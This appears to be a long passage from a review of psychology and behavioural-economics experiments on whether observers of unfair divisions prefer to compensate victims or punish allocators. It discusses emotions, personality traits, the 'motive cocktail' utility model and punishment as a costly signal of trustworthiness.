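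Young people may also respond in both ways. Van Doorn and Brouwers describe a study by Will and colleagues (2013) in which adolescents watched others exclude a peer. Those who were better at judging the excluded peer's mood did more to compensate the peer and more to punish the people responsible. Exclusion is a different harm from an unfair division, but the result suggests that concern for a victim doesn't always lead people away from punishment.

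### When the money seems real

Leliveld ran another experiment almost identical to van Doorn and colleagues' baseline. An allocator kept 80 of 100 chips, and 73 observers with 50 chips each chose between compensating the recipient, punishing the allocator and keeping their chips. Twenty-seven compensated (37%), 26 punished (35.6%) and 20 kept everything (27.4%).

| Study | Division | Could observers do both? | Compensate only | Punish only | Both | Neither |
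|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Doorn and colleagues, pooled baseline | 80:20 | No | 39% | 7% | – | 54% |
| Leliveld | 80:20 | No | 37% | 36% | – | 27% |
| Lotz and colleagues | 100:0 | Yes | 32% | 7% | 43% | 19% |

Van Doorn and Brouwers's review reports Leliveld's results only for two halves of the sample, observers who scored high and low on a questionnaire about concern for others. The figures come from a 2012 article by Leliveld and colleagues and match those in the dissertation. The more concerned observers chose compensation more often than punishment, while 22.2% of the less concerned observers compensated and 47.2% punished. The review doesn't report that the sample as a whole was evenly divided between the two. Both the review and the dissertation also wrongly give 54.4% as the share of more concerned observers who compensated. The dissertation's own count is 19 out of 37, or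 51.4%.

Participants in Leliveld's experiments seem to have believed they were spending money, which is what matters for explaining their choices. In an earlier experiment, in which 38 students could only compensate, Leliveld told them that each of their 50 chips was worth 10 eurocents, for a total of €5. At the end of each experiment, participants learned its real purpose and received €2 for taking part, apparently regardless of what they had chosen. Lotz and colleagues likewise led their observers to think that they were watching real people, and gave them €5 to spend. Van Doorn and Brouwers do not make clear whether those observers kept any money they had left.

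Van Doorn and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' choices were hypothetical, but argue that this should make punishment easier, because nobody has to pay for it. They therefore expect the preference for compensation to be at least as strong with real money. Leliveld's results suggest otherwise. In van Doorn's student experiment, 7.5% punished after a single unfair division and 56.7% compensated. Leliveld's participants saw the same 80:20 division and had the same options at the same ratio, but 35.6% punished and 37% compensated.

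Besides belief in the money, the two experiments differ in wording. Van Doorn and colleagues offered their participants the chance to "punish Mark", which may sound harsh for a dispute over $30. Fehr and Fischbacher avoided the word, and Leliveld avoided "compensation" in the instructions for the earlier experiment. If the instructions for the later experiment were just as neutral, some of Leliveld's punishers may have been willing to take money from an unfair allocator but would rather not call it punishment. It may also matter that Leliveld's observers thought a real person had just been greedy, while van Doorn and colleagues' participants were reading about Mark.

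People may spend more on helping or punishing when they see a decision than when they plan for possible ones. Leliveld's 38 students decided in advance how much to give for every possible division, and they allotted about 8 chips to a recipient who got 20 out of 100. Observers who saw an allocator make that division spent about 14. The two groups were in separate experiments, so this comparison is only suggestive. Jordan and colleagues made a similar comparison for punishment within a single experiment and found only a small difference.

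### Deciding for someone else

The best-known evidence for punitive third parties comes from FeldmanHall, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues (2014), in *Fairness violations elicit greater punishment on behalf of another than for oneself*. A New York University press release, PsyPost's *Compensation and punishment* (2014), describes how their game works. One player proposes a division of $10, and the other can accept it or choose one of four alternatives. For a $9–$1 proposal, the outcomes are:

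| Option | Allocator | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $9 | $1 |
| Punish | $1 | $1 |
| Split equally | $5 | $5 |
| Compensate | $9 | $9 |
| Reverse | $1 | $9 |

Victims were most likely to choose "compensate", even after a $9–$1 proposal. In other sessions, third parties decided on the victim's behalf, with no effect on their own payoff. They chose "reverse" significantly more often than victims did. In further experiments, FeldmanHall and colleagues had more than 500 people take each role at different times. The same people who favoured "compensate" as victims moved to "reverse" when deciding for someone else.

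The paper therefore supports two claims that sound like opposites: that people prefer compensation, as the victims did, and that third parties are punitive, as the people deciding for others were. Its title mentions only the punishment. In the abstract, FeldmanHall and colleagues report both findings and conclude that people prefer other ways of restoring justice to "punishment alone".

Reversing the split is restitution rather than punishment in the sense used so far, because it takes $8 from the allocator and gives it to the recipient. The restitution is generous, since $4 would have made the two equal. A third party who wanted only to hurt the allocator could have chosen "punish", which also leaves the allocator with $1 but gives the recipient nothing extra, so choosing "reverse" means wanting the recipient to have the money as well.

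Third parties could also have given the recipient $9 by choosing "compensate", which would have left the allocator with $9. Those who preferred "reverse" chose to take $8 from the allocator even though this made no difference to the recipient or themselves. So they did want to punish the allocator. But they also helped the victim, much as people did in Lotz and colleagues' experiment. In van Doorn and colleagues' games, people could punish only by giving up the chance to help Rick.

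FeldmanHall and colleagues' result also seems to contradict Fehr and Fischbacher's finding that victims punished more heavily than observers did. But victims had quite different options in the two games. In Fehr and Fischbacher's game, victims could not recover any money and could only pay to reduce the allocator's. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' game, a victim could go from $1 to $9 for free. People may well want revenge less once they have been fully repaid, which would explain the difference without any general rule about whether victims or observers are more punitive.

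### Increasing the compensation step by step

Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019), in *Why we don't always punish*, tested how much compensation victims need before they stop preferring to punish. They paid 150 online participants a bonus based on one randomly chosen decision. After an allocator offered 10 cents out of a dollar, the victim could punish by reversing the split, which left the allocator with 10 cents and gave the victim 90. The alternative let the allocator keep 90 cents and gave the victim an amount that varied from 10 to 90 cents. Victims punished less often as this amount increased, with the rate falling by almost 50 percentage points between 10 and 90 cents. At 90 cents, most victims no longer chose to punish.

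Self-interest could explain much of this decline. The punitive option always paid the victim 90 cents, so a victim who turned it down for 50 cents of compensation gave up 40 cents. A purely selfish victim, with no interest in what happened to the allocator, would also choose the punitive option until the alternative paid 90 cents. If the statistical model counts the amounts in ten-cent steps, as it seems to, the estimates imply that a typical victim would be indifferent between the two options at about 88 cents, close to the selfish victim's 90.

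The decisions in which both options paid the victim 90 cents are more informative, because the victim had no financial reason to prefer either. Heffner and FeldmanHall included a set of these decisions that varied only in how much the allocator would lose if punished. Most victims left the allocator alone, and the size of the possible punishment made no significant difference (p = .21).

The same participants also made these decisions as third parties, and Heffner and FeldmanHall report a similar pattern. This does not fit easily with the 2014 study, where third parties had moved towards the "reverse" option. Leaving the allocator with 10 cents corresponds to that option, and leaving both players with 90 cents corresponds to "compensate". Both results could be right if third parties punish more than victims do but still become less punitive as compensation rises. But the later experiment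 makes it harder to say that people who decide for others at no cost will usually want punishment.

In a second experiment, 200 people used sliders to set their own and the allocator's final payoffs. For a proposal of average unfairness, victims took about 28 cents from the allocator and added about 34 cents to their own payoff. Both amounts rose as proposals became more unfair, but compensation rose faster. Here too, people who could combine the two responses generally did. Because the victims were compensating themselves, their preference for compensation is weaker evidence than an observer's would be.

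### Does the cost to the observer matter?

People usually support punishment more strongly than compensation when researchers ask them to rate how much a perpetrator should suffer or how much a victim should receive, and the answer costs them nothing. Gummerum, Van Dillen and colleagues (2016) cite experiments by Van Prooijen (2010) in which third parties generally preferred hypothetical punishment, although those who felt close to the victim were more likely to compensate. Van Doorn and Brouwers explain that in some of these experiments, the perpetrator would pay for either response. In others, participants could request information to help them decide whether justice had been done, and they asked for more about the perpetrator's punishment than about the victim's compensation.

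Van Doorn and Brouwers suggest that cost explains the difference. People who must spend their own money think more carefully, and may then notice the victim's needs or the benefits of being seen to help. When responding is free, people go with their first reaction, which tends to be punitive. Cost has to affect the choice indirectly, because if both responses cost the same, the expense makes both equally less attractive and gives no reason to prefer one.

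The evidence that people punish more when it costs them nothing is mixed. Third parties in FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment paid nothing and did become more punitive. Those in Heffner and FeldmanHall's experiment also paid nothing, but full compensation still reduced their interest in punishment. Leliveld's observers, who apparently thought they were spending their own money, punished about as often as they compensated. None of these experiments varied the cost alone. An experimenter could do so by giving all observers $50 to spend but letting only some of them keep what they don't use.

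Van Prooijen's comparison also includes restitution, in which the perpetrator compensates the victim. The perpetrator then loses money under either restitution or punishment. Participants who want the perpetrator to suffer have less reason to reject restitution than to reject a payment from the observer, so restitution might be expected to be more popular than compensation from the observer. It was not, which suggests that punishment had some appeal in those cases beyond making the perpetrator lose money.

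Adams and Mullen (2015) found that people were less willing to compensate a victim after hearing that the perpetrator had been punished, but just as willing to punish a perpetrator after hearing that the victim had been compensated. People seemed to consider the matter settled once the perpetrator was punished. Van Doorn and Brouwers discuss this experiment and another that points the other way, in which participants recommended less community service for a thief whose victim had insurance. Whether repairing the harm reduces the demand for punishment may depend on whether people think of insurance as undoing the harm or as making it less serious to begin with.

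### Petty unfairness and serious crime

The rating studies also tend to involve more serious wrongs than an $80–$20 split. Van Doorn and Brouwers describe work by Gromet and Darley in which people considered punishment more necessary for more serious crimes. Punishment might be rare in the games because nobody has suffered very much.

Heffner and FeldmanHall asked 271 people to rate how much punishment and compensation were deserved for 29 crimes, ranging from disorderly conduct to murder. Some participants imagined themselves as the victim and others as an outside observer. Both ratings increased with severity, but punishment increased faster. Heffner and FeldmanHall take this as evidence that the preference for compensation extends to real crimes, but in their estimates for the imagined victims, compensation scored higher than punishment only for crimes at least one and a half standard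 deviations less serious than average. At average severity, punishment scored about 21 on a scale from −50 to 50, and compensation about 13.

Even this comparison depends on the two scales measuring the same thing. Each ran from none to "a lot", and Heffner and FeldmanHall deliberately let participants decide what "a lot" meant. For a stolen wallet, a lot of compensation might be $500, while a lot of punishment might be a year in prison. The safer conclusion is that support for both responses increases with severity, rather than that punishment overtakes compensation at a particular point.

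Severity is also hard to separate from whether compensation is possible. Van Doorn and colleagues cite a study in which observers recommended more punishment for a carjacking that killed the victim than for one that caused only material damage. The more severe crime also made it impossible to compensate the victim. A cleaner test would compare small and large losses that money could fully restore, for example when an allocator keeps 80% of $10 and when one keeps 80% of $10,000.

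Some findings on public attitudes fit with the games. Van Doorn and Brouwers cite a review by Roberts and Stalans, who concluded that the public generally favours restorative procedures, including compensation, especially for less serious crimes, young offenders and first offences. Similarly, punishment in van Doorn and colleagues' experiments increased most clearly when Mark had been unfair several times. Victims' reactions also seem to matter. Gromet and colleagues (2012) found that people wanted less punishment after learning that a victim was satisfied with a restorative meeting, whatever the severity of the offence. Observers could not get that sort of information from Mark or Rick.

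### Whose side the players are on

Mark and Rick are also strangers to the observer, who has no more reason to side with one than the other. In *Intergroup bias influences third-party punishment and compensation*, by contrast, the dictator and the recipient could each belong to the participant's own group or to a different one. The 163 participants watched a dictator game and chose between punishing the dictator and compensating the recipient.

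Observers often chose not to punish dictators from their own group, but they compensated victims from both groups. They punished as often as they compensated only when a dictator from the other group had treated a member of their own group unfairly. In van Doorn and colleagues' experiments, neither a long record of unfairness nor a threefold price advantage for punishment had made it as common as compensation. This contrast suggests that an observer's loyalties can matter as much as the unfairness itself.

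## Why observers compensate or punish

An observer who spends $10 on Rick may feel sorry for him, be angry with Mark, dislike hurting people, or like that each dollar turns into three. The observer may also reason that compensation is certain to make up some of Rick's loss, while punishment might not change how Mark behaves. Any of these reasons could lead someone to spend the $10, and one person can have several at once. But they should lead to different choices in other cases, such as when Rick never learns that Mark was unfair, or when Mark splits the money evenly.

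### Concern for the victim

If concern for the victim drives compensation, people who care more about others should compensate more often. The questionnaire that Leliveld's 73 observers completed measured empathic concern, the tendency to feel sympathy for people in trouble. Combining the percentages in Van Doorn and Brouwers's review with the totals in Leliveld's dissertation gives these numbers for the higher and lower scorers:

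| Empathic concern | Compensated | Punished | Kept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (37 people) | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| Lower (36 people) | 8 | 17 | 11 |

Among those who acted, 68% of the higher group chose compensation, compared with 32% of the lower group. This is equivalent to a correlation of about .36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two things rise together perfectly. *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2017) gives .21 and .24 as average correlations in personality and social psychology, so this relationship is fairly strong, although it is based on only 53 people.

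Zhao and colleagues studied which kind of kindness matters when observers compensate or punish. The Big Five, one of the two main models of personality, includes a trait called agreeableness. Psychologists divide it into compassion (caring about other people's feelings) and politeness (respecting others and not taking advantage of them). The other model, HEXACO, has a trait called honesty-humility, which resembles politeness, and a narrower form of agreeableness, which means being patient and forgiving. The study's 340 online workers first divided 10 points with a stranger. They then became observers, and half could only punish while the other half could only compensate. Each observer had 5 points to spend, and every point spent took three points from the violator or gave three to the victim.

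| Trait | Correlation with own generosity as allocator | With spending on punishment | With spending on compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion (Big Five) | .13 | .14 | .27 |
| Politeness (Big Five) | .20 | −.01 | .11 |
| Honesty-humility (HEXACO) | .30 | −.03 | .11 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | .01 | .01 | .11 |

Polite people were more generous when they divided the points themselves, but they were not reliably more willing to give up points when somebody else was unfair. Compassionate people were more willing, mainly when they could compensate the victim. The evidence that compassion has little to do with punishment is weaker. The correlation between the two was .14, which just missed statistical significance (p = .07) and became significant when Zhao and colleagues put back the participants who had failed their comprehension questions. With about 170 people in each group, the difference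 between .14 and the .27 for compensation could also easily be chance.

They argue that compassionate people respond specifically to mistreatment, because the correlation between compassion and compensation fell from .32 when the allocator gave nothing to .12 when the split was even. But their statistical model showed no sign that the effect of compassion depended on how unfair the division was (p > .68), so compassionate people may simply give more whether or not the division is unfair.

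An observer who wants to comfort the victim has less reason to act if the victim doesn't know about the unfair division. *Prosocial consequences of third-party anger* (van Doorn, Zeelenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that Lotz and colleagues found that the role of empathy depended on whether the victim knew, while anger was associated with efforts to restore justice in either case. Some observers therefore seem to want to correct the injustice even if the victim has no hurt feelings to soothe.

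### Anger at the allocator

Anger is the obvious explanation for punishment, and it predicts that people who anger easily will punish more. Rodrigues, Nagowski and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism*, using questionnaires on trait anger (how easily someone gets angry) and trait altruism. Their 57 participants watched a fictitious allocator divide 8 cents in each of three blocks of 45 rounds. Participants could only punish in the first block, only compensate in the second, and do either or both in the third. Each cent they spent changed the target's payoff by one cent.

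| Response | Other response available? | Trait anger | Trait altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | No | .30 (p = .035) | .21 (p = .138) |
| Punishment | Yes | .25 (p = .080) | −.05 (p = .710) |
| Compensation | No | .13 (p = .377) | .22 (p = .124) |
| Compensation | Yes | .03 (p = .849) | .30 (p = .036) |

The figures are standardised regression coefficients, which can be read much like correlations. When both options are available, angrier observers tend to punish more, and more altruistic observers tend to compensate more. When punishment is the only option, more altruistic observers may also punish slightly more, perhaps because they have no other way to object.

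The study is too small to establish this pattern. The link between anger and punishment when both options are available, which gives the paper its title, has a p-value of .08. A second analysis, which used both responses together to predict anger, gave a clearer result for punishment (.31, p = .025). Rodrigues and colleagues found no significant evidence that the influence of either trait depended on which options were available. The block with both options came last for every participant, so practice or boredom could have affected those choices. Unlike Leliveld and colleagues, they found no link between empathic concern and either response, but their questionnaire was so unreliable that this is weak evidence that no link exists.

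Van Doorn, Zeelenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 122 Dutch students, who answered comparable questionnaires and could spend imaginary money on both punishment and compensation. Trait anger predicted how much they spent on punishment (.23) but not on compensation (.05). Empathic concern predicted compensation (.20), and its coefficient for punishment (.15) was not significant.

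Ohtsubo, Sasaki and colleagues (2018), in *Within-Individual Associations among Third-Party Intervention Strategies*, measured the feelings that particular divisions provoked. They showed 87 students in Kobe five divisions of 100 yen made by students at another university, with photographs of both players. For each division, the observer had 100 yen and could raise or lower the payoff of either player, or both, by two yen for each yen spent. Because no allocator could have more than the observer started with, envy is an unlikely reason for punishing. After seeing their first unfair division, 29% of the students punished the allocator and 55% helped the recipient.

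Punishment correlated positively with anger at the unfair allocator (.33) and negatively with sympathy for that person (−.26). Helping correlated with sympathy for the victim (.25). Ohtsubo and colleagues had also predicted that helping would correlate with anger, but they count this prediction as unsupported because the correlation of .21 was not quite significant. It rose to .24 and became significant when they took sex into account, since 71% of the women helped but only 34% of the men did. Anger may therefore have been almost as closely related to helping as sympathy was.

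Correlations like these don't show what caused what. The Kobe students rated their feelings after deciding, so some may have reported more anger to justify having just taken someone's money. Another trait could also cause both the feeling and the choice. Someone who pays close attention to unfairness, for instance, may be angrier with Mark, sorrier for Rick and more willing to spend money, even if neither feeling causes the spending. The same problem affects a finding in Van Doorn and Brouwers's review that people trained in compassion-related meditation compensated victims more than people who had never meditated. The training may have changed them, or they may already have been unusually kind.

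### Making observers angry

Experiments that change people's emotions avoid this problem. Nelissen and Zeelenberg (2009), in *Moral emotions as determinants of third-party punishment*, manipulated anger and guilt separately and concluded that either emotion was enough to cause punishment, but neither was necessary.

Anger can also lead observers to compensate the victim. In van Doorn, Zeelenberg and colleagues' first study, half of the 122 students described a time they had been angry, and the others described an ordinary day. All of them then imagined watching Mark keep €60 of €100 and give Rick €40. They had €50 to spend on compensating Rick, punishing Mark, or both.

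| | After recalling anger | After recalling an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Average spent on compensation | €4.49 | €2.51 |
| Average spent on punishment | €2.46 | €1.80 |
| Gave Rick anything | 65% | 54% |
| Took anything from Mark | 44% | 32% |

The increase in compensation was statistically significant (p = .029), but the increase in punishment was not (p = .316). Van Doorn and colleagues conclude that anger promotes help for the victim. The evidence that anger promotes help more than punishment is weaker. The percentages in the last two rows, calculated from their counts, rise by 11 and 12 points, so anger added about as many punishers as compensators. The effect on compensation is also no longer significant without three people who spent unusually large amounts (p = .079).

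The second study used an unfair division to make people angry. Students who imagined an €80–€20 split reported more anger than those who imagined an even one, and far more of them compensated Rick than punished Mark. But the unfair split also left Rick with less money, so the students may have compensated him out of sympathy. Having people recall an unrelated event that angered them is a better test of anger's effect, because Rick's situation stays the same.

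*Testing the Prosocial Effectiveness of the Prototypical Moral Emotions*, by Van de Vyver and Abrams, examines moral outrage, the anger people feel at a violation of moral standards. According to a review by Van Doorn and Brouwers, outraged observers in the study's three-person game compensated victims more than other observers did, but didn't punish more. The review also describes an experiment by Gummerum and colleagues, in which observers spent more on compensation when they were led to focus their anger on what had happened to the victim rather than on themselves.

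In *I'm So Angry I Could Help You* (2016), Thulin and Bicchieri argue that moral outrage drives people to compensate victims as well as punish violators. If outraged people want justice or want to uphold a community's values, giving victims what they should have had can serve that purpose too. Thulin's dissertation reports that outrage motivates compensation for victims of norm violations, while empathic concern motivates it in other situations. On this view, people would help Rick out of outrage because Mark cheated him of a fair share, but out of sympathy if he had lost the money by accident.

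Leliveld and colleagues' result doesn't fit this division very well. The victims in their study had suffered a norm violation, yet empathic concern still predicted who would compensate them. Both emotions probably contribute, in proportions that vary between experiments.

People who anger easily tend to punish, but making people angry can lead them to compensate. The difference may arise because Van Doorn and colleagues measured trait anger with statements such as "I have a fiery temper", which describe irritability more than anger on somebody else's behalf. A person who rarely loses their temper can still be outraged when Mark keeps €80.

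*What elicits third-party anger?* reports that people can become angry at a moral violation even if it does no serious harm. In such cases there is nobody to compensate, so an angry observer can respond only by punishing or criticising the violator. In Mark and Rick's game, there is someone to blame, but there is also a loss that the observer could repair.

### Reluctance to do harm

Observers may also prefer compensation because it fits the principle of doing no harm, as van Doorn and colleagues suggest. If this reason is important, people should avoid punishing even when they have no other way to respond. When experimenters removed the option to compensate, most people who would have compensated did not punish.

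An absolute rule against harm cannot be common, however. When Lotz and colleagues let observers both compensate and punish, almost half took money from the allocator, although they could have spent everything on the victim. People also seem to dislike more than carrying out the punishment themselves, because few wanted a second observer to punish Mark for them. Any reluctance must be fairly mild and concern the harm itself more than who inflicts it.

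Compassion can make people punish less, even when they feel it for someone other than the victim. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which people punished a cheater less after the researchers had made them feel compassion for an unrelated person. Because the researchers created the compassion, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between compassion and punishment would be.

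Restitution would distinguish a reluctance to harm Mark from a dislike of waste. An observer who only dislikes waste should be happy to move $15 from Mark to Rick, but one who dislikes harming people should still hesitate. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' study, third parties often reversed an unfair split, so at least some people don't mind causing a loss if the victim gains from it.

### Concern for the total payoff

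If people compensate because they like others to have more money, they should also give to the recipient of an even split. Nearly a quarter did so in one of van Doorn and colleagues' control conditions, as did almost 30% of Zhao and colleagues' observers, and 22 of the 87 Kobe students (25%) helped the recipient of a fair division. But in the second study on third-party anger, only 3% compensated Rick after an even split, compared with 40% after an unfair one, so liking others to have more money can explain very little of the compensation in that study.

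Rodrigues and colleagues' experiment is also hard to explain by this motive alone. Each cent an observer gave up added only one cent to the recipient's payoff, so an observer who only wanted to increase payoffs would compensate only if they valued a stranger's money more than their own. Participants who had both options still spent 39% of the money available for compensation and 28% of the money available for punishment. But at most 8 cents were at stake, so they may not have thought very hard about the price.

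In the Kobe experiment, observers could also reward allocators who gave away more than half. Of the 48 students who helped the victim of an unfair allocator, 45 also rewarded a generous one, compared with only 9 of the other 39. Helping and rewarding had a correlation of .72, compared with .21 for punishment and helping and .18 for punishment and rewarding. When Ohtsubo and colleagues counted only exact 50:50 splits as fair, the correlation between helping and rewarding fell to .54 but was still by far the largest of the three.

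Helping and rewarding therefore seem to come from the same disposition, and punishment mostly from another. Ohtsubo and colleagues think that helpers and rewarders are signalling that they are cooperative, but people might also respond in these ways because they want to increase the total payoff, since both responses add money, or because they want to help whoever has less. A generous allocator, by definition, ended up with less than the recipient, so rewarding the allocator also helped the poorer player. To distinguish these motives, an experimenter would have to let people reward an allocator who had behaved well without becoming the poorer of the two.

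### The certainty of repair

Compensation is sure to help the victim, but whether punishment improves the violator's behaviour depends on how the violator reacts. Van Doorn and Brouwers suggest that people may doubt the effect of criminal punishment for a similar reason, and cite statistics showing that 67.8% of former prisoners in the United States were arrested again within three years. However, they have no direct evidence that such doubts lead people to prefer compensation.

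If people hold back from punishing because they are unsure it will work, they should punish more when a penalty is likely to change behaviour. Observers in van Doorn and colleagues' repeated games did not reliably punish more, but they had no assurance that the allocator would learn from a penalty. A more direct experiment would tell observers that, say, nine out of ten punished allocators later divide the money evenly. Another could keep punishment unchanged and give compensation a 50% chance of not reaching the victim.

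Even then, uncertainty should matter only to people who punish in order to change behaviour. Someone who punishes Mark because they think he deserves to lose money can be as sure of the result as someone who compensates the victim. Van Doorn and Brouwers describe an experiment by Carlsmith in which people deciding on prison sentences asked more often how serious the offence was than whether the offender was dangerous.

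### The motive cocktail model

Studying one motive at a time makes it hard to see how motives combine. Wu and colleagues therefore put several into one formula and estimated each motive's strength separately for each person. They call the result a "motive cocktail".

Participants played the intervene-or-watch task. In each round, they saw a division of 100 tokens and received 50 tokens of their own. They then accepted or refused one offer, such as paying 20 tokens to take 60 from the allocator. The offers combined five levels of inequality (from 50:50 to 90:10), five costs (10 to 50 tokens), two effectiveness ratios (1:1.5 and 1:3) and two responses (compensating the recipient or punishing the allocator). Everyone faced each of the resulting 100 situations three times. A random tenth of the rounds determined participants' payment. The instructions said that the allocators and recipients were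 real people, but they did not exist.

The 157 students in the laboratory accepted 25% of the offers to help and 18% of the offers to punish. To explain their choices, Wu and colleagues gave each outcome a utility:

U = x − α × [max(m − x, 0) + max(r − x, 0)] − β × [max(x − m, 0) + max(x − r, 0)] − γ × δ × max(m − r, 0) + ω × (m + r) + κ × max(r − m, 0)

As before, x is the observer's payoff, m the allocator's and r the recipient's. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt, Wu and colleagues do not divide α and β by the number of other players. The first x represents self-interest, and seven other motives make up the cocktail. Two of them, η-no and η-yes, act through δ, which shrinks the gap between the allocator and the recipient.

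| Motive | Parameter | Effect on punishing | Effect on helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disliking having less than others | α | Increases it | Reduces it |
| Disliking having more than others | β | Usually increases it | Increases it |
| Disliking the allocator having more than the recipient | γ | Increases it | Increases it |
| Wanting the other two to have more in total | ω | Reduces it | Increases it |
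| Wanting the recipient to end up ahead | κ | Increases it if the recipient would overtake | Increases it if the recipient would overtake |
| Discounting the gap when doing nothing | η-no | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Discounting the gap that remains after acting | η-yes | Increases it | Increases it |

κ can also be negative, for people who dislike seeing the recipient overtake the allocator. Participants in the experiment tended to want the recipient to end up ahead. This differs from earlier research in which people disliked reversing others' positions, perhaps because luck, rather than someone's choice, had created the inequality in those studies.

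The person accepts an offer with probability 1/(1 + e^(λ(U-no − U-yes))), where U-no and U-yes are the utilities of refusing and accepting. The probability is 50% when the two utilities are equal, and λ (lambda) determines how consistently the person chooses the option with higher utility.

Suppose Mark has 80 tokens, Rick has 20 and the observer can spend 20 at a ratio of 1:3. Helping leaves Mark and Rick with 80 each, and punishing leaves them with 20 each. The observer ends up with 30 either way. Both responses make Mark and Rick equal, so the benefit from closing their gap is the same. The utility of helping minus that of punishing is 120ω + 20β − 100α. If α and β are both 0.1, the observer will prefer to help once ω exceeds about 0.07, which means valuing another person's token at about 7% of their own. The model thus accounts for the general preference for helping, even among people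 who dislike being behind.

To check whether they needed all seven motives, Wu and colleagues compared seven models. The first assumed that people intervene at random and the second that they act only from self-interest. The rest added α and β, then γ, ω, κ and finally the two η parameters. The researchers scored each model with the corrected Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Each addition improved the score, and the full model had a probability above 99.99% of being the best of the seven for the group. The researchers also generated artificial choices from the simpler models and never mistook them for choices from the full one, so the full model's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

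It is less clear that ω measures a concern for the total payoff, because an observer who liked helping victims and disliked harming anyone would make much the same choices in this task. Researchers could distinguish these motives by letting observers give money to the allocator, or move money from the allocator to the recipient.

Wu and colleagues also used the model to simulate other experiments. In one, a player robbed another, and observers punished the robber more than they compensated the victim. The simulation reproduced this preference only after the researchers set ω to zero, assuming that people stop caring about total payoffs after a robbery. They made the same assumption for victims to reproduce Fehr and Fischbacher's finding that victims punish more than observers do. Both assumptions are reasonable, but Wu and colleagues did not measure ω in either situation, so the simulations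 show that the model can fit these results but not that it would have predicted them.

### How cost shrinks the gap

The two η parameters describe what Wu and colleagues call inequality discounting. The idea is that when an intervention is expensive, people act as if the gap between the allocator and the recipient were smaller than it is. The formula is δ = 2/(1 + e^(η × cost/50)), with η-no for the utility of refusing an offer and η-yes for the utility of accepting it. If η is zero, δ is always 1 and the gap counts in full.

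For example, an observer with an η-no of 2 might see an 80:20 split. If helping costs 10 tokens, δ is about 0.8, so leaving the gap of 60 alone feels like leaving one of 48. If helping costs 50 tokens, δ falls to 0.24 and the gap feels like about 14. The observer refuses the 50-token offer partly because of the cost and partly because the unfairness now seems too small to worry about.

A high η-yes has the opposite effect. Suppose the observer pays 20 tokens at a ratio of 1:1.5, which cuts the gap from 60 to 30. With an η-yes of 2, the remaining 30 counts as only about 19, so the intervention seems more successful than it was. Observers with a high η-yes are willing to pay even when their money does little to reduce the gap, and Wu and colleagues found that they attended less to the effectiveness ratio.

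As the division became more unfair, participants became more willing to intervene, but this increase was smaller when intervening was expensive. Discounting explains the smaller increase, because a high cost also reduces how much the unfairness matters. A simple dislike of spending money would make intervening less attractive by the same amount, however unfair the division. Wu and colleagues inferred discounting from participants' choices and never asked them how large the gap seemed, so people may see the inequality clearly and find reasons to ignore it.

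### Differences between people

Wu and colleagues sorted the laboratory participants into three groups by their choices. "Rational moralists" (47%) rarely intervened unless it cost little. "Justice warriors" (35%) intervened often when the division was very unfair. "Pragmatic helpers" (18%) intervened often regardless of the inequality or cost, and preferred helping to punishing. Rational moralists had the highest η-no, and justice warriors had the highest η-yes. People with a high η-no also scored as more selfish and less empathic on questionnaires (correlations of .22 and .25 in absolute value, controlling for related parameters).

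All the main findings held up in the online experiment, with 1,258 students from more than 60 countries. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance. η-no correlated less strongly with selfishness (.16) and empathy (.12) in this experiment. The same three groups appeared, but they made up only 61% of the sample. The other 39% seemed to choose at random or follow a simple rule, such as looking only at the cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to lack of effort, since these participants did worse on attention checks. They left these participants out of the analyses of individual motives.

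That is probably right for most of them. But 72 people consistently accepted offers to help and refused offers to punish, whatever the division or the price. Some may have been rushing through the task. Others may have decided to help anyone and harm no one, a rule that a formula for weighing payoffs would not capture.

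## What the choice does to reputation and to later unfairness

An observer who compensates Rick or punishes Mark gets nothing back when players are anonymous and meet only once. Outside the laboratory, other people often find out what the observer did and may treat the observer differently because of it. Mark may also divide the money differently next time, and so may other allocators who hear what happened to him.

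### Punishment as a signal

People may punish selfishness partly to show that they are not selfish themselves. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) model this idea in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*. Signallers decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to punish someone, and choosers see that decision before accepting or rejecting them as partners. Trustworthy signallers gain most by cooperating with a partner who trusts them, while exploitative signallers gain most by cheating. Choosers cannot see which type they are facing.

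Some signallers lose little by punishing and others lose a lot, and the model assumes that trustworthy people more often lose little. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons. First, punishing Mark may protect Rick from further unfairness, and Rick may return the favour. Such favours should benefit people most when their circumstances already make honesty worthwhile. Second, trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them if Mark retaliates.

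Suppose that 500 of 1,000 signallers are trustworthy and 500 are exploitative, and that a chooser gains $1 from a trustworthy partner and loses $2 to an exploitative one. Punishing is cheap for 40% of the trustworthy signallers and 10% of the exploitative ones. Helping a third party is cheap for 80% of the trustworthy signallers and 10% of the exploitative ones. Within each type, whether punishing is cheap for a signaller is independent of whether helping is. Signallers punish or help only when it is cheap.

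| Signallers | Trustworthy | Exploitative | Result of accepting them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | −$500 |
| Punish | 200 | 50 | +$100 |
| Do not punish | 300 | 450 | −$600 |
| Punish but do not help | 40 | 45 | −$50 |
| Help but do not punish | 240 | 45 | +$150 |

If punishing is the only possible signal, choosers should accept people who punish and reject everyone else. If helping is also possible, someone who punishes but does not help is too risky to accept, and choosers can ignore punishment.

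More generally, let b be the chance that a signaller is trustworthy times the gain from accepting one, and c the chance that a signaller is exploitative times the loss from accepting one. Punishing can work as a signal by itself if cheap punishment is more than c/b times as common among trustworthy signallers as among exploitative ones, and expensive punishment is more than b/c times as common among exploitative signallers as among trustworthy ones. The example meets both conditions, since the first ratio is 4 and the threshold is 2, and the second ratio is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.5.

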